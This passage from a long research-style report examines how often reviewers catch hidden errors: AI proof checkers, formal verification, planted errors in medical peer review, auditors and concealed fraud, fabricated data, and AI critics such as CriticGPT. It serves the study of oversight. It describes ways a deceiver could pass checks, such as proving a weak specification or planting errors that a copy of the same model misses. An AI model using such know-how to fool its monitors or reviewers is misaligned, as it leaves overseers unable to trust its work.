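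Sun then had the model go through each proof step by step, writing out any missing reasoning and stating which earlier results or outside theorems it was using. If the model could not complete a step, it did not accept the proof. It accepted none of the 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to accept 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of those three, it did not assume a property that specialists in the field take for granted.

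Ten invalid proofs is a small sample, and a method that catches only 80% of invalid proofs would catch all ten about one time in nine. False alarms could also be a problem. If 1 proof in 10 were invalid and the same rates held, only about 29% of the rejected proofs would be wrong. But an author can often answer this kind of false alarm by adding a sentence to explain the convention.

AI checkers do worse on whole papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a test of two methods on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors. Even with eight attempts at each paper, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the corrections. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed, so the number of false alarms is unknown. An expert would have to read every report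 to find out, whereas a computer could discard the failed attempts to break contest programs.

Researchers know less about how well experts spot false proofs that AI models write to look convincing. Ospanov and colleagues had a model plant errors in correct solutions so that each would earn a particular mark. When two experts graded 50 of these solutions, about 83% of the intended marks were within one point of the experts' marks. The experts evidently caught most of the errors, although readers without a marking scheme might do worse.

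*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an easier way to collect false proofs. It takes statements from the abstracts of research papers, alters them so that they become false, and asks AI models to prove them. If the original statement was true, any proof of the altered one must contain an error, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is wrong. The paper uses this method to measure how often models claim to prove something false. Giving the same proofs to human or AI graders could also show how often graders detect false proofs.

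### When a computer checks every step

These difficulties led Voevodsky to computer-checked proofs. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules. Fatigue and the author's reputation don't affect the check. Voevodsky said he no longer had to worry about making mistakes or about convincing others that his arguments were right. In the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, by contrast, a computer worked through many cases but did not check the argument that those cases were enough.

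If a proof passes a computer check, an error can survive only in the definitions, the statement of the theorem, or the checking program. Many people use the same checking program, so one thorough examination of it benefits them all. The definitions and the statement differ for each theorem, and a person still has to decide whether they mean what the author says they mean.

It can be hard to tell whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formal statement that uses subtraction may therefore differ from the theorem a mathematician sees in it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examines mismatches of this kind in collections of problems used to test AI models. In the study, two models compared each formal statement with the original problem. Both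 found most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. They were much better at spotting explicit differences, such as a wrong definition, than at judging whether the formal version preserved the intended meaning.

People still do some of this checking by hand. In another test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, an AI model translated theorems from recent papers into Lean, and a human expert checked each translation. Checking a translated theorem is far less work than checking its proof, since a theorem may take a few lines to state and hundreds of pages to prove.

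The same method works for software, where the theorem is a claim about what a program does. Until recently it took too much work for most projects. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found, because the properties didn't hold until the bugs were fixed.

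A proof about a program can rule out errors that testing would almost never reveal. Anthropic's proofs for one library show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

But the guarantee is limited to the statement. In this example, it covers programs that do one thing at a time, inputs below the size limit and one class of error. A program that passes could still calculate the wrong result or accept a secret password, because neither requires a memory error.

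Someone who wants to deceive a reviewer would therefore concentrate on the statement being proved. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the computer will accept the proof. A careful reader can see that the output should also have to contain every item in the input. But for a payment system or a web browser, nobody may be able to write down everything the program should and shouldn't do. The company can at least write the requirements itself, or have someone independent write them, so that the programmer cannot choose what to prove.

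## How many planted errors do reviewers of research papers find?

A mathematician can in principle check a proof by reading it. Readers can't fully check a medical paper this way, because it describes events they didn't see, such as how doctors assigned patients to treatments. Before publishing a paper, a journal usually sends it to experts in the field for peer review. These reviewers point out its weaknesses and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Since the 1990s, several researchers have tested peer review by sending reviewers papers with planted errors.

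### A quarter to a third of the errors

In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an invented trial in which a drug appeared to relieve migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of the Annals of Emergency Medicine, and 203 replied. On average, they found about a third of the major errors and just under a quarter of the minor ones. About two-thirds of the reviewers who replied didn't notice that the results didn't support the paper's conclusions.

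Reviewers at the British Medical Journal (BMJ) did no better. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. According to American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition*, reviewers in an earlier experiment by Nylenna scored an average of 1.7 out of 4 for the flaws they caught, and more than a third made no comment on the methods.

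*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the largest of these experiments, also at the BMJ. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. They sent the reports to about 600 reviewers, one at a time, several months apart. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about scientific publishing.

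A second paper on the same experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), gives the averages. Reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some of the increase probably came from weaker reviewers dropping out. Those who stopped after the first report had found 2.11 of its major errors, while those who continued had found 2.67.

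In all three reports, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where the researchers had not really assigned participants by chance. Anyone who knows how to assess a trial would check this first. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

### Rejecting a paper without finding its errors

The planted errors made the BMJ papers so poor that reviewers should have recommended rejecting them, and most did. Before they received the second paper, some reviewers attended a day of training and others worked through a training package at home. The table shows how each group handled that paper.

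| Training | Major errors found (of 9) | Share of major errors found | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 24% | 76% |
| One-day course | 2.96 | 33% | 84% |
| Package at home | 3.14 | 35% | 92% |

The untrained reviewers missed 76% of the major errors, but 76% of these reviewers still recommended rejection. They could do this because each paper had nine major errors, and one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper.

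This makes the rejection rate a poor guide to how reviewers would treat a paper with only one planted error, and someone trying to deceive a journal would have no reason to add more. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is then about 95% (1 − 0.71⁹) with nine errors, but only 29% with one. Real reviewers differ in how thorough they are, so more than 5% of them probably noticed none of the nine.

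Reviewers' recommendations can also change without a change in how many weaknesses they find. Godlee and colleagues removed the authors' names from some copies of their test paper. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as the others, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high. Asking reviewers to sign their reports also did not change how many weaknesses they found.

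The low detection rates may partly reflect reviewers who stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had unknowingly reviewed a BMJ paper with eight planted errors, probably the one from 1998. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers also did just enough to justify rejection. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility.

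Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't reject a paper had no reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. At the BMJ, more than 60% of those who rejected each paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the rest. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%. The 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%, evidently because they missed the other errors rather than chose not to list them.

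None of these experiments measured false alarms. Every manuscript was flawed, so a reviewer who rejected them all would have been right every time.

### Would better conditions help?

Training modestly raised the share of major errors found in the second paper, from 24% to about a third, but by the third paper, roughly six months later, the advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, including the one at the BMJ, and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the results varied a lot between trials.

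In contrast, Braz and colleagues greatly improved programmers' detection rate just by drawing their attention to security. The BMJ's reviewers presumably already knew to look for weak methods, so a course that told them to had less to teach them.

Reviewers also had little time and limited information. Those in the BMJ training experiment spent just under two hours on a paper, without pay. They had no access to the underlying data, so they could not have caught invented results that were consistent with each other. The researchers told them the papers were part of a study, but not that the papers contained planted errors. Some worked this out when they came across the original articles, and said they then looked harder.

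Whether reviewers know they are in a study seems to matter less. One group in the 1998 BMJ experiment believed it was doing an ordinary review, but Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups.

Reviewers would probably find more than a third of the errors if an organisation paid them, gave them the data and warned them that a paper contained at least one error. But the Pvote reviewers had a similar warning and plenty of help, and they still missed the hardest bug.

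### AI models and errors that authors admitted

AI models can read papers much faster than people can, and they don't get bored. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors that the authors had missed. It used SPOT, a collection of real errors in papers from ten scientific fields.

Running a contest program can show whether it is wrong, but a scientific paper can't be tested this way, so Son and colleagues relied on authors' admissions of error. They started with papers that authors had withdrawn and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers anonymously report problems in published work. They kept only errors that the authors had acknowledged, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Authors had corrected 59 of these errors and retracted their papers over the other 32. Requiring acknowledgment makes the collection unusually reliable,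 but it leaves out cases where authors disputed or ignored the criticism.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched an acknowledged error, so someone checking them would have read about 15 that didn't match for each one that did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10%, and the remaining eight models found 6% or less.

Each model's success rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated images and almost none of the errors in equations. An overseer could use both models, but would then have to deal with the false alarms from both.

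The models rarely found the same real error twice in eight runs. Filtering out false alarms by keeping only the problems a model reported repeatedly would therefore have removed most of the correct reports too.

Experts who examined some of the reports found that the models often misread the paper. In one chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, but both were correct because the lower figure was for the final mixture and the higher one was for the acid before mixing. In a mathematics paper, the authors had found a gap that undermined two of their main theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported errors only in the one section that the gap did not affect, and those reports were wrong. An editor who trusted either model would have been right to reject the paper but would not have learned about the gap.

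Some reports that match no acknowledged error may still be correct. In the same chemistry paper, Gemini flagged a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times too small. Son and colleagues think this was a real mistake, but it was the only such case the experts came across.

A later study had more favourable results. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). GPT-5 is a stronger model than o3, but the task was also easier in one respect because any real mistake counted, and most were minor. In the SPOT test, a model got credit only for an error that had led to a correction or retraction. A model that reports mostly real but trivial mistakes can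 raise few false alarms and still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

### Errors planted by AI models

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models both to plant errors and to look for them. They started with papers accepted at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to alter each paper so that one of its main claims no longer held. They discarded errors that the model judged too easy, then gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the same model and discarded any error that it found. The final set has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

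Five models then searched these papers, each listing up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best overall. The planted error was its first choice in 9% of the papers, among its first three in 19%, and among its first ten in 39%.

As with the contest programs in REFUTE, selecting hard cases lowered these scores. The last filter gives a rough idea of how much. GPT-5 had planted 1,358 of the errors that reached it, and a fresh copy of GPT-5 found 726 of them, or 53%. That copy had the advantage of being told that someone had broken one of the paper's claims. But an earlier filter had already removed most of the easy errors, so GPT-5 would probably have found well over half of the errors it originally planted.

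The filter also shows that a model can fail to recognise errors it wrote itself. This matters when one copy of a model checks another's work, since both may miss the same errors. Using a different model doesn't necessarily help. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 did best of the other models on GPT-5's surviving errors, finding 28% of them with ten suggestions, but GPT-5 itself found 31% on this second search, which was scored more leniently.

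GPT-5's 39% isn't comparable to the similar share of major errors that human reviewers found in the medical journals. The BMJ's reviewers were writing a general assessment of a paper with nine major errors that nobody had filtered for difficulty. GPT-5 only had to look for errors, and each paper had one that an earlier search had missed. Xi and colleagues had people check whether the planted errors were valid, but did not measure how many of those errors human reviewers would find.

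The instructions given to a reviewer probably matter for AI models as well. Xi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Shah (2023) in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. Conferences have begun to use AI for general reviews. AAAI, a major AI conference, added AI-written reviews to those by human experts for its 2026 meeting.

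The models in these tests are now out of date, and newer ones probably find more errors, as they do in contest programs. Progress on papers may be slower, because a model can't check a suspected error by running the paper, as it can with a program. AI checkers still missed many of the known errors in the 2026 test on mathematics papers.

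## How much concealed fraud do auditors find?

Someone who steals from an employer has to keep the theft hidden for as long as it lasts, and often knows who will look for it and how. In most of the peer-review experiments, nobody was trying to keep the errors hidden. Code reviewers rarely face an opponent with as much practice as a bookkeeper who has been through five annual audits. The bookkeeper knows which documents the auditors ask for and what kind of explanation satisfies them. If the auditors change their checks, the bookkeeper can change the paperwork before their next visit.

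In an external audit, a company pays an independent firm to examine its annual accounts. The auditors check samples of transactions and offer reasonable assurance, but no guarantee, that the accounts contain no material error or fraud, meaning none large enough to affect investors' decisions. Internal auditors work for the organisation itself and examine its procedures throughout the year. A forensic audit usually begins when someone already suspects fraud, and the investigators trace particular payments, recover files and interview people. Fraud is more common in the cases they investigate than in the accounts external auditors examine, most of which are honest.

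Auditors also differ in which types of fraud they feel responsible for detecting. DeZoort and Harrison (2018), in *Understanding Auditors' Sense of Responsibility for Detecting Fraud Within Organizations*, surveyed 878 auditors as part of an experiment. External auditors felt most responsible for detecting financial statement fraud, while internal auditors felt about equally responsible for every type.

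### How known frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External audits exposed no more than 3%, although external auditors checked the accounts of 83% of the victims.

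These figures are shares of discovered frauds, not the rates at which auditors detect fraud. If a colleague reports a theft in March, auditors who arrive in December have no chance to discover it. Many of the thefts were also too small to matter in an external audit. The median loss in the frauds that external auditors did find was more than $300,000.

Just over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. A fraudster can prepare documents for an auditor but still has to work beside colleagues and deal with customers who know what they paid. Large corporate frauds come to light in a similar way. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not depend mainly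 on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward each made people more likely to blow the whistle.

Fraud by people with more authority lasts longer. In the ACFE survey, the median fraud by an owner or executive went on for 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Senior people can often override the checks that would catch someone else.

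ACFE also reports that employees at organisations with fraud-awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so about 67% of the whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for this, employees with training were only about 1.2 times as likely to report a fraud as those without.

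A more basic limitation is that the survey leaves out every fraud that nobody noticed. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had recently investigated, and included it only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. These rules also exclude tips that turned out to be wrong, so nobody can use the survey to calculate a false-alarm rate for tips. 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign, most often living beyond their means, but some honest employees live beyond their means too, and the survey has no comparison group of honest employees. ACFE's best-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, is an estimate by its members, not a measurement.

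### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. It also audited about a fifth of large US public companies, all of which soon needed a new auditor. The new auditors had strong reason to check these companies' accounts thoroughly. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

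Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted cases of misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They assumed that misconduct had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. If both assumptions hold, the share of misconduct that normally comes to light is the rate of discovery at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients.

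The table shows the result for four kinds of misconduct. The individual counts follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues published.

| What came to light | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than a clerical error | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
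| SEC action over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |
| Securities fraud alleged in a shareholder lawsuit | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on the top two rows, because a new auditor is well placed to find bad accounting but may never learn of other frauds, such as secret price-fixing. Together, these rows show 58 cases among 353 companies (16.4%) and 131 among 2,404 (5.4%). Dividing 5.4% by 16.4% gives a detection rate of about 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

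The next step is to estimate how common fraud is. If *F* means that a company is committing fraud, then

P(*F*) = P(*F* and caught) / P(caught, given *F*).

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Since only about a third of such frauds (33.2%) came to light, this suggests that about one large company in ten was committing securities fraud (3.39% / 0.332 = 10.2%).

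Auditors helped expose only a small part of the fraud that was discovered. In an average year, about 0.8% of large companies were committing a fraud that an auditor later helped expose. If 10% were committing fraud in total, auditors helped expose roughly 8% of it. This estimate is very rough because the two percentages come from different sets of lawsuits.

The one-third estimate is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Of the 189 cases behind it, 168 are corrections to accounts, which Dyck and colleagues do not count as fraud. Only 21 are frauds detected by auditors, seven at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. The 10% figure comes from applying a detection rate for accounting problems to securities fraud of every kind. Using the 47% from the bottom row of the table instead would lower it to about 7%.

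Dyck and colleagues argue that their method, if anything, understates hidden fraud, because even the new auditors must have missed something. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misconduct at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be 27%, and about 13% of large companies would have been committing securities fraud. But the method could also overstate hidden fraud. A nervous new auditor might demand a correction that another auditor would have considered unnecessary, so former Andersen clients could have more corrections without having had more hidden misconduct.

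Two other explanations look less likely. Andersen's clients might have been more dishonest, but before the collapse they scored no worse than other companies on standard indicators of accounting manipulation. The scrutiny might have exposed frauds sooner without exposing more of them. The other companies should then have had more discoveries in the following years, as their own frauds came to light, but Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups from 2004 to 2006.

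Detection also depends on whether the authorities act on the warnings they receive. Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, but took no action against him.

The US Internal Revenue Service audits some taxpayers at random, which avoids studying only people who have already aroused suspicion, but its examiners can still miss evasion. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), by Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, compared these random audits with data from other enforcement work. The random audits had missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits count as their owners' income. After correcting for this, the paper estimates that the top 1% of earners fail to report more than 20% of their true income. Sophisticated evasion that random audits do not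 detect accounts for six percentage points of that.

Their explanation is that better concealment has a fixed cost, so it is most worthwhile for people with a lot of income to hide and a relatively high chance of an audit. More frequent audits may therefore catch more simple evasion while pushing wealthy evaders towards methods that auditors miss.

### Auditors who were looking at a fraud

In each of two experiments, by Jamal and colleagues (1995) and Johnson and colleagues (2001), fewer than half of the audit partners found a fraud planted in the case materials. Partners are the most senior people in an audit firm, so lack of experience can't explain the result. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) cites both experiments.

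Hobson and colleagues tested whether auditors could recognise deception in what chief executives say. They took excerpts from ten companies' conference calls with financial analysts. Five of the companies later had to correct the results they had discussed on the calls, in cases linked to fraud, an official investigation or a lawsuit. Thirty-one auditors, with an average of 24 years' experience, each judged four companies. The auditors knew that half of the ten were fraudulent.

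Without further guidance, the auditors detected at most half of the fraudulent companies, no better than a coin toss, and wrongly flagged fewer than half of the others.

The researchers told some auditors beforehand that people who deceive others often feel uncomfortable about it, and that this discomfort is a cue to deception. These auditors identified the fraudulent companies more than half the time. They were also better at picking out the sentences that concerned the fraud, which would help an audit team decide what to investigate next. The same instruction did not help students, who still performed no better than chance, according to the Illinois News Bureau. Braz and colleagues had similar success to that with the auditors when they told programmers to look for security problems.

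The experienced auditors therefore seem to have been able to recognise the signs but to have habitually explained them away. Hobson and colleagues trace this habit to how audit firms treat suspicion. Investigating a possible fraud takes extra work and strains relations with the client. In one experiment they cite, auditors who pursued such suspicions received lower performance ratings. Auditors who expose fraud at a client lose that client about half the time, and the main US whistleblower reward scheme excludes them. An auditor who is penalised for every false alarm and gains little from finding real fraud will learn to raise few alarms, including correct ones.

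This habit looks worse in the experiment than it would at work, because half of the companies in the experiment were fraudulent. In an ordinary year, an auditor who trusts every client will usually be right. When the auditor is wrong, the company's investors bear the cost.

More effort doesn't help much if auditors put it into the wrong check. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which auditors faced with a higher risk of fraud mostly examined more transactions of every kind, which was no better at uncovering fraud. Few designed a check for the specific risk. However, they worked alone, and in a real audit their superiors might have suggested better checks.

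Auditors can miss fraud even with a larger sample. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 invoices are false. A random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 200 has about an 18% chance. But if the thief has forged a matching order and delivery note for each false invoice, the auditor may draw one and still see nothing wrong.

### Evidence that the fraudster does not control

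In the ACFE survey, 39% of frauds involved false paper documents, 33% involved altered ones, and only 11% involved no concealment. An auditor who compares one of the company's documents with another may therefore miss a fraud if the fraudster made the documents consistent.

Someone outside the company can provide better evidence. *Effective Methods for Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2023) is based on interviews with 24 experienced external auditors about how they had caught fraud in ordinary audits. They described 58 methods. One of the methods they used most often was positive confirmation, in which the auditor asks an outside party, such as a bank or customer, to reply directly about whether the company's figures are right. To defeat this check, a fraudster has to corrupt or impersonate the outside party as well as forge the company's records. Impersonation is much easier if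 the auditor sends the request to an address the company supplied.

Another useful approach is to audit without warning, so that fraudsters can't prepare. At organisations that carried out surprise audits, the median fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 8 months and cost $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 elsewhere. Some organisations make employees rotate between jobs or take holidays, so that a colleague sees their work. The median fraud at these organisations lasted 8 months instead of 12. This makes sense for frauds that need constant attention, and ACFE lists refusing to take holidays among the warning signs linked to the longest frauds.

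The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to these measures, because organisations that use surprise audits tend to be larger and to have other safeguards. An ineffective check could also look effective if an organisation never discovers its longest frauds, since that would shorten the median duration. That seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Keeping a false story consistent can be expensive. Dyck and colleagues describe how the Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years with accounting tricks and a series of bad acquisitions. The acquisitions alone cost $300 million. Olympus could afford the expense, and the loss stayed hidden even though each year of concealment exposed auditors and employees to more transactions that made little commercial sense.

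### Inventing data that looks real

Scientists who invent data face a similar problem, because real measurements are related in ways they may not know about. In *Just Post It*, Uri Simonsohn, who studies research methods, argues that it is difficult to fabricate data without leaving traces, partly because doing so requires a good understanding of the phenomenon being studied.

Few researchers who fabricate data seem to get caught. In surveys, about 2% of researchers admit to having fabricated or falsified data at least once. The United States and the Netherlands together have about 300,000 researchers, so 2% would be 6,000 people. About a dozen cases a year are discovered in the two countries, which adds up to 360 over a 30-year career, or 6% of the number who would admit to it. This is a crude calculation, and people who have fabricated data may not admit it even in an anonymous survey.

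In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink and colleagues (2019) tested how well statistical methods could detect invented data. They asked psychologists to make up results for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Each psychologist invented averages and measures of spread for several groups of imaginary participants. The psychologists knew the researchers would try to detect the fabrication, but not how, and the three whose data were hardest to detect won an extra $50. The researchers compared the 39 invented sets of results with 36 sets from laboratories that had run the experiments.

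| Statistical test | Invented sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread too similar across groups, allowing for natural differences | 9 (23%) | 0 |
| The same test, ignoring natural differences | 39 (100%) | 36 (100%) |
| Differences between the sexes suspiciously close to zero | 12 (31%) | 6 (17%) |
| Ten tests combined | 25 (64%) | 15 (42%) |

The test in the top row relies on real groups varying by different amounts, while people who invent numbers tend to make the groups too alike. It raised no false alarms on the 36 genuine sets but missed 30 of the 39 fabrications. With so few genuine sets, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%, and at that rate most accusations would be false if fabrication were rare. When the researchers made an unrealistic assumption about how much the groups should vary, the same test flagged every set, genuine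 or fabricated, so it would have looked perfect to an investigator who tried it only on suspected frauds.

Combining tests caught more of the invented data but also produced many more false alarms. A fabricator can get one feature right and another wrong, so Hartgerink and colleagues warn against treating a dataset as genuine just because it passes some of the tests.

The size of the invented effects was a better clue. The psychologists knew that the experiments were supposed to find an effect, and they made it too large. In each of the four experiments, between 54% and 67% of the invented effects were larger than every genuine one. A cutoff at the largest genuine effect would therefore have caught more than half of the inventions with no false alarms. But that cutoff was chosen from the same data it was tested on, so it would probably do worse on new data, as would Wheeler's five checks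 for malicious code.

The fabricators' methods may have mattered too. Suppose someone compared one real effect with one invented effect and always guessed that the larger was invented. They would have been right about 80% of the time for psychologists who had made up the numbers themselves, but only about 60% of the time for the 11 who had used a random number generator, where chance is 50%. The groups were small and the psychologists had chosen their own methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

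A second experiment used individual participants' raw data from a task that measures how quickly people name the colour of a printed word. It compared 28 invented datasets with 21 genuine ones. Several methods told them apart fairly well to excellently, including tests of whether different measurements were related as they are in real data. For example, people who respond more slowly on average usually vary more from one response to the next. A test of how often each digit appeared did no better than chance.

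Some fabricated results are arithmetically impossible. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right. A test called GRIM looks for such averages. Anyone can confirm one in seconds, but it may be a typing error rather than fraud. In *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) examined GRIM and three other methods, and described earlier research on tools for detecting fraudulent data as largely inconsistent.

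Hartgerink and colleagues recommend comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic, and they oppose running their tests automatically on large numbers of papers. The comparison is possible only if someone has done the same kind of study honestly, so it helps little with the first study of a new phenomenon.

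## How well do AI reviewers find errors in code and text?

An AI critic could point out flaws that a human reviewer would miss. Researchers at OpenAI tested this on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Since then, AI reviewers have become part of everyday software development, and some have found serious vulnerabilities in programs that people had examined for decades.

### Criticising summaries

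Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story about a king named Steve in a medieval kingdom. A good criticism was that the story is set in a video game.

In one experiment, paid reviewers tried to list every flaw in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms from an AI model. Reviewers with this help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer, though most of the extra flaws were minor.

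For a harder test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw hidden in each. Unaided reviewers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and reviewers with help found it 45% of the time. The writers accepted 71% of the criticisms from reviewers with help and 73% of those from unaided reviewers, so false alarms were hardly more common with help. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws, although the texts were at most about 3,000 words long. Reviewers were told to read only as much as they needed, which may have lowered both detection rates.

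Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the model could write summaries, recognise flawed ones and explain their flaws. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. To measure recognition, they chose the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure explanation, they had the model criticise both and chose the one whose criticism people judged less serious. Both methods beat choosing at random, but recognition worked better, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models.

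The model therefore seems to have detected some flaws it couldn't explain, much as Gemini 3 Pro repaired some contest programs without finding an input that broke them. However, a model may also rate a summary as poor because it resembles a careless writer's work, without detecting any particular flaw. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, by contrast, the model's criticisms were a better guide than its ratings.

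Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. This is encouraging for adversarial oversight, although the pattern was less consistent on other tasks and the researchers did not claim it would always hold.

### A critic trained on planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not always enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT to write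 critiques that people would rate highly.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code. But they wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

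Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the real bug but also more likely to include a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and changing how much credit they gave longer ones when choosing among them. They did not know which balance would be best for training AI models.

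Human editing removed some of CriticGPT's false alarms. Contractors who edited its comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than contractors who worked without it.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor did so for 6% of answers. The critic therefore found real problems that people had overlooked, but most of its objections did not lead to a much lower rating.

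Critics did not significantly help contractors who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem was correct. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing time. They had sampled many attempts to get each correct solution, but gave the critic only one attempt to find the error in the wrong one.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

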